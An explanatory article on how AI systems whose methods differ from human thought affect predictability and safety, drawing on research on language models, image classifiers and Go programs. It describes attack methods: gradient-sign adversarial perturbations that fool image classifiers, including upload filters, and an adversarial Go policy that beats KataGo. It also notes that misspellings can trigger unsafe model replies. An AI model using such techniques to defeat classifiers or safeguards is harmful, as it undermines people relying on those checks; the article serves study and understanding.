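# How AI systems that think unlike humans affect predictability and safety

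## What it means for an AI system to think unlike a human

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines for tasks people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, playing chess or translating a letter. Most of today's systems are neural networks, which are large collections of connected, simple numerical units. A training procedure gradually adjusts the connections to improve the network's outputs. The most familiar systems are large language models, which learn to predict text and usually get further training in following instructions or solving problems.

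An AI system that thinks unlike a human can match a person at a task while using a different method. People can predict what others will do largely because they are alike, so they may find such a system harder to predict, and an unpredictable machine is hard to use safely. But the difference may also be harmless or even helpful, since a machine with unfamiliar weaknesses may lack the familiar ones. There is no general answer to how the difference affects safety, because "unlike a human" and "predictable" each have several meanings.

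### Behaviour, method and motives

An AI system may resemble people in its behaviour, its method or its motives. Its behaviour includes its mistakes as well as its right answers. Its method consists of the representations it uses, which are patterns of numbers inside it that stand for a word, a face or a quantity, and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that works on them. Its motives are the ends its conduct serves. A system can resemble people in some of these ways but not others.

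*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) uses the Rubik's cube as a simple example. Mathematicians with a great deal of computing power have shown that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. Griffiths describes the machine's solution as a gigantic lookup table of shortest paths, with little underlying structure. The fastest people need around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences, each for a particular stage, and work through intermediate goals such as finishing one side. The two methods have almost nothing in common, but someone who saw only the scrambled cube and then the solved one could not tell which had been used.

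Cognitive scientists usually describe this difference using three levels of analysis from the vision researcher David Marr. These are the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure and representations it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) repeat Marr's illustration in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, where one explanation of bird flight deals with lift and aerodynamics and another with feathers, muscles and bones. Two systems can solve the same problem but differ in their procedures, representations or physical parts.

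Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts human choices in tasks outside its training better than the models psychologists designed for those tasks. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) applies Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence to the question of whether Centaur thinks like a person. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm on the same basic operations. Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to a person. When experimenters removed the task instructions or made them misleading, its predictions often still fit the choices people had made with the original instructions. People given different instructions would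 have chosen differently, which suggests that Centaur does not use what the instructions mean.

Shared mistakes are also weak evidence of a shared method. The 2023 essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* points out that very different methods can lead to the same wrong answer. One reader replied with a long list of brain-imaging papers that find parallels between language models and the human brain. The essay's author answered that these parallels concern only the parts of the brain that process language, not the rest of human thought.

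Linguists also disagree about how closely language models' processing resembles people's. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics, addresses the warning that matching human behaviour does not show that a model uses the same algorithm. It does not accept that models are alien in general, and cites a growing body of work that finds in neural networks the kinds of structure linguists had already proposed for human language. Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) instead interprets the research as showing that language models tend to process linguistic content differently from humans, however fluent their output. Griffiths and colleagues hold that networks now combine familiar elements into new wholes about as well as people do on the same tests, yet a misspelling or a change of capitals can still cause a model to give an unsafe reply. The similarity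 between human and model methods seems to be a matter of degree and to vary from one ability to the next, and it cannot be measured from outputs alone.

Motives are harder still to read from behaviour. Animals act from internal drives such as hunger, curiosity and self-preservation, and Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, contrasts them with language models, which he regards as passive. Developers train these models to imitate human writing and to give replies that human judges approve of. A courteous, frank-sounding answer is therefore what the training would produce, whatever lay behind it. Among people the same manner is at least some evidence of good will. (Whether a system with inhuman motives could be safe at all is a separate dispute.)

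### The next action, the result and the failures

A system can be predictable in its final result but not in its next action, or the reverse. An onlooker watching a machine solve a Rubik's Cube sees no plan in its turns and can't predict the next one, but knows the machine will solve the cube within 20 moves. With a human solver it may be the other way round. An onlooker who knows the method can often guess the next sequence, but can't be sure the solver won't make a mistake.

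Safety also requires predicting a third thing, which is when the system will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%, but they respond differently to winding roads and fog. The first car's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is and follows a simple S-shaped curve. The second's depends on how thick the fog is, and two more cars' performance depends on both. For the last two, any pattern is complicated, if there is one at all. An owner can therefore avoid using the first car on winding roads, but has only the average to help predict how the last car will do on a given trip.

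The paper argues more broadly that predictability should take priority over performance. As a general rule this is debatable. Few people would accept a much weaker chess program because its blunders were easy to anticipate, and the paper itself allows that people often want outputs they could not have foreseen. The case is stronger where failures injure someone, because a rule for refusing dangerous jobs works only if somebody can recognise those jobs in advance. A predictable system can still be dangerous, as a car that crashed on every journey would be, but people would know not to use it.

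### How people predict one another

A chess player can predict her opponent's next move by imagining that she has the opponent's beliefs and goals, using her own decision-making to work out what she would do, and expecting the opponent to do the same. In philosophy, the simulation theory holds that this is our main way of understanding other minds. Its chief rival, the theory-theory, holds that people rely on a tacit set of laws about minds, for example that people who want something will, other things being equal, do what they believe will get it. Many philosophers now think people do some of both.

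The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) recounts an exchange that bears directly on machines, though it wasn't about AI. Daniel Dennett objected that simulating another person is really a way of using a theory. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks what they will do when the wind blows has to rely on what they know of physics, and Dennett asked why pretending to be another person should be any different. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that imagining being a bridge does require a theory of bridges, but a person can simulate another person without a theory to guide them, because their minds are relevantly similar and one can run a process like the other's.

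If Heal and Goldman are right, imagining oneself in a machine's place is reliable only to the extent that the machine's method and motives resemble one's own. The theory-theory has a similar problem, because people developed their everyday laws of the mind around other people. The simulation theory also predicts that people will make the error of attributing to others what they themselves would think or want, unless they make an effort to correct for differences. This default often works well enough between two people in the same situation. With a machine, it can lead users to expect failures where a person would fail, which is often wrong for language models.

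People also predict one another by inferring one skill from another. For example, nobody tests new lawyers on every task the job involves, but passing the bar exam, which they must do in order to practise, is a good sign that they can do much of it. Someone who can analyse a set of facts under exam conditions has normally spent years reading cases, and can usually also follow a client's instructions and notice when a document is missing. An AI system that passes the same exam has shown that it can produce good answers to exam questions, but the pass is weaker evidence of these other abilities, because people learned that the abilities go together from long experience with human candidates, not with machines.

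Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, state the problem in the language of measurement. In the simplest model of a test, the score *X* on a question is

*X* = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the hidden ability, λ is how strongly the answer depends on that ability, α is a baseline and ε is noise. Test designers estimate these quantities from human answers. To carry a score's meaning over to another group, they need what statisticians call measurement invariance: anyone with the same ξ must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. For a language model that met similar questions in its training data, a right answer may depend much less on legal skill than it does for a student. λ has changed, and the examiner cannot see it in the score.

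An AI model can easily get a human-looking score on a personality test even if its answers reflect only a tendency to pick the same number. Such tests pair statements with their opposites and reverse the scores on the opposites. A model that answers "4 out of 5" to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" gets a 4 and a 2, which average to 3, close to the human average.

Exam results still have some value. Sühr and colleagues do not claim that machines lack the abilities in question, only that someone has to check afresh whether the results reflect those abilities. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) adds that a professional exam normally comes at the end of a long training, so a pass is partly evidence of that training. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) cites a preregistered study of commercial legal research tools that found invented or false content in 17 to 33% of cases.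 A lawyer who made such errors in a sixth of her research would lose her clients, however well she had done on the bar exam. The tools studied are no longer current, though, and the study did not test them on that exam.

### Why differences should be expected

Griffiths explains why a machine's method would differ from a person's by starting with human minds. He argues that they have the form they do because of three limits, and that much of what looks like intelligence in general is a way of coping with those limits.

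People have limited time. Everything a person learns has to come from well under a million hours of experience, and some lessons must come much faster. For example, people living near tigers had to learn to recognise one from few examples to survive. Human learners therefore depend on strong inductive biases, meaning whatever besides the data inclines a learner towards one conclusion over another. People also have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. They therefore break problems into parts and set themselves subgoals, as the cube solver does, whereas with enough computation they could plan straight through to the end. People also have limited communication. They cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they teach, talk, write things down and found institutions that outlast their members.

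AI systems do not face these limits as humans do. Developers who want more data can often buy or generate it. Griffiths calculates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from as much text as a person would produce by talking nonstop for more than 5,000 years. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that later models learned from trillions of words or word-parts, at least ten thousand times as many as the perhaps 10 to 100 million words a human learner encounters. Developers can also add processors and copy what one system has learned to another. Griffiths notes that the destruction of one system therefore need not be a bad outcome, provided its data reaches the next copy.

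Griffiths explains human traits by the constraints people face, so an AI system that lacks one of those constraints need not develop the corresponding trait, though it may anyway. Griffiths also expects human-like traits to return where the constraints do. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth has to learn from few observations, limit its computation and manage without constant instructions, so its designers might end up with something more like a human mind.

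Machines have their own limits. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) lists several for language models. The models take in text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, so they have no direct access to the letters. They also have no body. A standard model writes one token at a time and cannot change what it has written, although newer models reduce this limitation by working through a problem in writing before they answer, so that a later line can correct an earlier one. Language models also depend on large amounts of data. When researchers train them on a human-sized quantity of text, their linguistic abilities are far less impressive.

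The second cause of difference is the task a system learns to perform. McCoy and colleagues borrow an example from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and must find them again months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than their relatives the scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. Language models are first trained to predict the next word of Internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that these models would do better when the right answer was a likely string of words, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. They tested this on simple ciphers, in which one decodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places. A person who applies the rule letter by letter has no more trouble with improbable sentences than with probable ones, but GPT-4, then a leading model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the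 hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable.

Those figures are now out of date, and the analysis left out the later stages of training, which have become more important since. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely and adds its own pressures on how a system behaves. It is still possible to reason from what a system was trained to do to where it is likely to succeed or fail. The same reasoning also explains similarities to humans. Training a network to predict human writing pushes it to write like a human, though there is little reason to expect it to produce that writing the way a human does.

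### Aircraft and birds

Thinking unlike a human may not be a defect in a machine. In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, Banerjee (2025) argues that machines need not copy human thought, just as aeroplanes fly faster and further than any bird without flapping their wings. He argues that human thought is shaped by slow neurons and small memories, and that requiring machines to copy it could hold them back. He points to programs that use methods no person would use and already surpass people at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins.

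Banerjee also says the comparison with flight may be misleading, because flight follows physical laws that people understand well, whereas intelligence depends on goals, values and contexts. People who use an AI system want it to be safe, comprehensible and fair as well as effective.

The first half of that concession deserves more weight than he gives it. Engineers predict how an aeroplane will fly from aerodynamic theory and wind-tunnel tests of models, not by imagining what a bird would do, so its unlikeness to birds doesn't make it harder to predict. In Dennett's terms, it is like a bridge, whose behaviour we can predict from physics. No theory of comparable power exists for large neural networks, so people fall back on the methods they use to predict each other, which work best on minds like their own. The difficulty would then come from an unfamiliar method and the lack of a theory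 together, and it would shrink as the theory improved, even if the machine became no more human.

Thinking like a human has drawbacks too. Banerjee suggests that human-like reasoning may help with safety and trust, but he does not test this, and people are far from an ideal model. They deceive one another, get tired, and share blind spots that a second person will not catch. Minai would expect a generally intelligent machine to behave only as well as people expect other humans and trained animals to behave, which is short of perfect.

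Thinking unlike a human does not by itself determine whether a system is unpredictable or unsafe. Image classifiers, game-playing programs, language models and the agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, all differ from people in some way. For each system, we can ask which purposes and constraints produced the difference, whether the difference hid the system's next action, final result or failures from the people who relied on it, and which purposes and constraints determined whether anyone was harmed.

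## Image classifiers that rely on features people do not use

An image classifier gives a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Developers train it on pictures that people have already labelled. In the 2010s most classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across the whole picture. Developers usually trained and tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These networks became about as accurate as people on ordinary photographs, but they could mislabel a photograph that people could not tell apart from one the networks had labelled correctly.

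Anyone with access to a network can deliberately cause such failures with an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the network GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph by changing each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

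### How tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier. It multiplies the brightness *x* of each pixel by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Say that a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". An attacker may change each pixel by at most a tiny amount *e*. To turn a cat into a dog, she darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then lowers the score by *e* times the size of its weight, so the whole change is

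*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = *e* × *m* × *n*

where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of pixels.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.05, and *e* is 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 256 shades in an ordinary grey picture. In a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.05 × 400 = 0.2. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, it falls by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. That is enough to move the larger picture's score from +3 to −2 and flip its label, even though each pixel changes no more than in the smaller picture.

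Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by *e* × *m* × √*n*, or 0.05. The planned change moves the score a hundred times as far. A classifier for larger pictures might well have smaller weights, but that would weaken both kinds of change by the same factor.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so for these the researchers calculated which way to move each pixel in order to increase the network's error:

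change = *e* × sign(∇ₓ*J*)

Here *J* is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and ∇ₓ*J* gives how much *J* changes when each pixel's value increases slightly. This one calculation was enough to fool a wide variety of networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear ones, now looks too simple. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that a network's output is less linear in the direction of the planned change than in a random direction. The sum still shows how changes nobody can see may combine into a large one, but it only partly explains why deep networks are vulnerable.

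Developers can make a network more resistant to adversarial examples by training it on them. In the 2014 experiments, this cut one type of network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise barely helped, as expected. When the improved network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so a user could not have relied on low confidence as a warning of errors.

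### Features that predict the label but are invisible to people

An adversarial example made for one network is often misclassified by another with a different design and different training pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this happens because the networks have learned the same real patterns in the photographs, which people cannot see. If each network had only its own random faults, the same example would be unlikely to work on both.

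They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all the pictures. A useful feature is also robust if it still goes with the label after an attacker has made the worst small change δ that she is allowed:

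E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for labelling images correctly, so it favours any useful feature, robust or not. If a faint pattern of pixels predicts "cat" as well as a pair of ears does, training does not favour the ears.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog very slightly so that an existing network labelled it "cat", then gave it the label "cat" in the new set. They did the same to every picture in the set. Then they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels.

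When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the new network correctly labelled 63.3% of the ordinary pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Guessing would get 10%, and a network trained in the normal way got 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the new network got 87.9% and the normally trained one got 96.6%.

A second version of the experiment, in which the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, is more convincing. Every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A person who learned from what they could see in these images would think "cat" meant dog, and would then mislabel ordinary pictures. The network still labelled 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so the tiny alterations to the training images must have contained something that also distinguishes real cats.

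In the reverse experiment, the researchers made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly resistant network. The weakness therefore came largely from the data and from the goal of labelling it as accurately as possible.

One objection to this account is that some adversarial examples do not use predictive features at all, which Ilyas and colleagues accept. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible patterns are as useful as natural features, because if they were, one would expect a network to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns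 are connected to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, "invisible" is too strong a word for some of them, though a person still wouldn't notice the change to the image.

These objections do not undo the main result that a network can learn to recognise ordinary objects from information that people looking at the same pictures would miss. This makes its failures hard to foresee, because a person who inspects an altered picture finds nothing wrong with it. It also limits explanations of the network's answers, since, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, an explanation that mentions only ears and tails will leave out some of what produced the answer.

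Whether anyone comes to harm depends on whether someone wants the classifier to fail. Random noise hardly ever lines up with the weights, so a program that sorts holiday photographs can use invisible features quite safely. A program that screens uploads for banned pictures has opponents who will look for the right alteration, and the same features become a liability. (Researchers later found a weakness in Go programs that also took an opponent to expose.)

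### Texture and shape

Networks also differ from people in how they use features that both can detect. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They asked people and four networks to assign each of 1,280 such pictures to one of 16 categories. The instructions to people did not favour shape or texture.

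When people chose one of the two conflicting categories, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The four networks mostly chose the one that matched the texture. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose the shape category 22.1% of the time, and AlexNet, which had the highest rate of the four, chose it 42.9% of the time.

The likely reason is that developers trained the networks to give correct labels, and texture is often enough to label ImageNet photographs correctly, even if a network makes little use of shape. Another network in the study could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the outline of most objects, but its five best guesses included the correct category for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

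Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate on nearly every kind of distortion they tried, but less accurate on blurred pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a version trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on the ordinary photographs reached 76.7%. Training could therefore make the same design favour either texture or shape, and favouring shape did not have to reduce accuracy.

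A classifier's reliance on texture is much easier to manage than a reliance on patterns people cannot see. An owner who knows about the reliance on texture can expect errors on sketches and silhouettes and avoid using the classifier for those images.

### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

Two judges can be equally accurate but misclassify different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore measured error consistency in *Beyond accuracy*. Error consistency is how much more often two judges are both right or both wrong about the same picture than their accuracies alone would predict. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters.

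If judges with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ made their errors independently, they would be both right or both wrong on this share of the pictures:

*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Let *c*_obs be the share on which they actually are both right or both wrong. Then

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

If two judges each label 80 out of 100 pictures correctly, by chance they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so *c*_exp is 0.68. If they are actually both wrong on 14, each makes 6 errors that the other does not, which leaves 74 pictures that both get right. *c*_obs is then 0.88, and κ is 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.63. κ would be 1 if they made exactly the same 20 errors, and −0.25 if they never erred on the same picture.

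On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. If two judges each misclassified 20 of 100 pictures, they would share about nine errors at the first value and about five at the second, compared with four expected by chance.

CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, did no better at matching human errors, even though it had a leading score on a benchmark of similarity to the brain. Its κ was 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50, or about fifteen shared errors out of twenty in the same example.

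The pictures that people find hard would therefore be a poor guide to which of these pictures a network will get wrong. Testing them on another network would be a better one. The sixteen standard networks in the study agreed with one another more than people did, despite large differences in design. A second network of this kind is therefore a poor safeguard against the first one's failures, and a person would catch more of them.

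The measure is of little use for people or networks that are almost never wrong, and the results varied with the kind of picture. The errors of the networks that did best on ImageNet were more like people's than other networks' errors were for silhouettes, but less like people's for ordinary photographs.

### Whether more human-like representations help

If unfamiliar features cause these failures, giving networks more human-like representations might help. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found that the effect depends on how human-like the representations are.

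They compare representations through questions of the form "is *a* more like *b* or more like *c*?" People answer from their impressions of three pictures. For a network, researchers calculate which of its representations are closer together. Now imagine a teacher who tells a student about a new object using only answers to such questions. If ε is the share of questions on which the two would disagree, each answer carries at most this much useful information, in bits:

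*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The student needs at least 1/*C* answers for every bit. With 10% disagreement that is about 1.9 answers, and with 40% it is about 34. At 50% the answers carry no information, but at 90% the number is 1.9 again, because a student who knows that the teacher nearly always says the opposite can reverse the answers. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which students very similar or very dissimilar to the teacher learn quickly from a few examples and those in between learn slowly.

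Sucholutsky and Griffiths checked this with 491 vision networks and more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The networks most similar to people learned best from a few examples, and the least similar did better than those in the middle. The pattern was much the same for accuracy on unusual pictures. These figures are averages for five networks at each level of similarity, using the measure of similarity that best predicted performance:

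| Similarity to human representations | Natural photographs that fool most networks | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Black-and-white sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Middle | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The right-hand side of the U, where networks are most similar to people, is easier to believe than the left. A network that sorted pictures by a principle unrelated to the human one would disagree with people about half the time, and the theory predicts that learning is worst at that level of disagreement. The theory can therefore explain the good results at low similarity only if those networks disagree with people more often than chance. A simpler explanation may be that something else about one family of networks, BEiT, accounts for part of the curve, since all the networks in that family combined very low similarity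 with good learning from few examples.

Similarity also explained only about 20% of the differences in how well networks learned from a single example per class. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing than for everyday objects, and weakest for handwritten digits. These are correlations, so they cannot show that making a network more human-like would improve it.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the networks in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They suspected that vision models handle fine distinctions well, such as between dog breeds, but not broad ones, such as between animals and plants. In one standard classifier, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

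The researchers started with human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. They adjusted the representations of a large vision model until it gave similar answers, with low confidence where people disagreed. This "teacher" model then picked the odd one out in far more sets of three ImageNet photographs than people could have been paid to judge. The researchers then trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's answers and confidence.

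The models' judgments about broad categories changed the most. Before this training, the models picked the same odd one out as most people in 36% to 57% of cases, where guessing would give 33%. Afterwards, they did so in 66% to 69% of cases. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time.

Training also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. Before training, their uncertainty on the broad judgments had almost no relation to how long people took to answer, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. After training, the correlations rose to around 0.5. This makes the models more predictable, since a user can expect them to be unsure about roughly the comparisons the user would find difficult.

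Accuracy also rose in 32 of 40 comparisons when the models had to learn new classes from one example each. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that most networks misclassify, accuracy rose for every model, by as much as 9.5 percentage points.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but it does not show that the models can withstand an attack. The photographs in ImageNet-A are difficult but unaltered, and nobody has searched for the worst possible change to each pixel. The same is true of the first column of the table above.

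It is also unclear which people a model should resemble. In the preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their method ignores context, that people from different cultures may group things differently, and that human judgment has flaws a technical system might do better without. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that for tasks such as protein folding, the relevant patterns are physical, so human intuition about similarity is not much use.

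### How different people and networks still are

Some evidence suggests that people and networks are more alike than adversarial examples make them seem. *MAME*, which uses people's responses to explore which image changes they can detect, cites experiments in which attacks on a network's high-level representations also shifted the category that people perceived. Its own results are consistent with this, since people and networks were fairly well matched in the later stages of processing, which deal with complex features, though less so in the early stages, which deal with fine detail.

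People are still much harder to fool. The alteration that made a classifier of 3s and 7s wrong 99% of the time left the digits perfectly readable. But if some alterations influence people slightly, a network's sensitivity to them may be partly an exaggerated form of a human sensitivity. A person checking a classifier's answers would then not be a completely independent check.

The networks in the older experiments, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, are long out of date, and their scores are a poor guide to how often a system of 2026 would fail. But the general difference in what networks and people attend to had not disappeared by 2025. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, identified the properties that best accounted for odd-one-out choices by people and by networks. Most of the properties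 behind the human choices concerned meaning, such as whether a thing is food. The networks relied more on visual properties, such as being round or green, or on properties that mixed appearance with meaning. The main network in the study, VGG-16, was also old, but four others showed the same tendency.

Newer systems that handle both text and pictures also did not group pictures as people do, despite having learned from a vast amount of human writing. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave their odd-one-out test to two of Google's multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These matched human choices about as well as the better ordinary vision models, or slightly better, but clearly less well than the models trained on the teacher's judgments.

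## Go and chess programs that play unlike people

The best Go and chess programs are far stronger than any person, and some of their moves look so strange that chess commentators call them "engine moves". The effects of such differences are easy to study in games, because players record every move and the results measure each player's strength.

### Predictable results from unpredictable moves

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and Go players use similar systems. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score, which counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player rated *d* points above her opponent, it is

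*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

If *d* is 400, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so she should score about 91 points in 100 games. With an 800-point lead, she should score about 99. The formula doesn't use the players' moves, so a spectator who understands none of them can still predict the result.

The best-known example of an unpredictable move is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a former world champion. AlphaGo is a program made by Google's laboratory DeepMind to play Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board and each tries to surround more of it than the other. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an exceptionally strong and novel idea that people still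 discuss as an example of superhuman knowledge. AlphaGo won the game and the match.

Someone who knew how strong AlphaGo was could have predicted that it would probably win, but not that it would play move 37. If Lee had been able to foresee all of AlphaGo's moves, he could have played equally good moves himself, and AlphaGo would have had no advantage. But predicting the result requires a record of earlier games. Before the match AlphaGo had no public record against players of Lee's strength, so nobody could calculate a reliable rating for it.

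### Whether people can predict a stronger player

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the premise that the system is smarter than any person. He adds that the developers of game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, knew only that their program would try to win, not what it would do on each turn.

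Move 37 fits Yampolskiy's claim, but that claim rules out only perfect prediction. He allows that people may do better than chance, and in Go they can do much better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, compared more than 5.8 million moves by professional players with the moves a superhuman program considered best. About 40% were the same, so a professional who expected the program to choose the move she would play herself would have been right about that often.

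The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have worked it out alone. A person with an exact copy of a Go program could predict its next move by running the copy, without becoming any better at Go.

AlphaGo can only place a stone or pass, so people can know that its next move will injure nobody without knowing what the move will be. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible therefore does not apply to a Go program. Outside a game, a system may have many ways to reach its goal, and Yampolskiy argues that most of them would be unsafe or have bad side effects. Predicting the result is then not enough to ensure safety, unless something prevents the system from using the harmful ones.

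### A strategy that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs

The Elo formula assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to another. If Ann is a 10-to-1 favourite against Ben, and Ben is a 10-to-1 favourite against Carl, the formula makes Ann a 100-to-1 favourite against Carl. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program that loses to amateurs but nearly always beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, even at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human.

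KataGo learned Go mostly by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their program, which they call an adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. When searching for a move, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's likely replies. These predictions were good enough for the adversary, a poor Go player, to beat the far stronger KataGo.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without exploring possible continuations before moving. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule limiting when KataGo could pass, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

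So they trained another, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This one gets KataGo to build a large group of stones joined in a ring. A player captures a group in Go by filling every empty point next to it, and KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, so it is no more useful as a warning than the confidence of a classifier fooled by an adversarial example.

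Searching further ahead did not solve the problem. Programmers measure a Go program's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games against this adversary. With 4,096 visits, when it is already much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

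People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent. People who knew about the ring could predict when KataGo would make a terrible move, even though they still could not predict its best moves.

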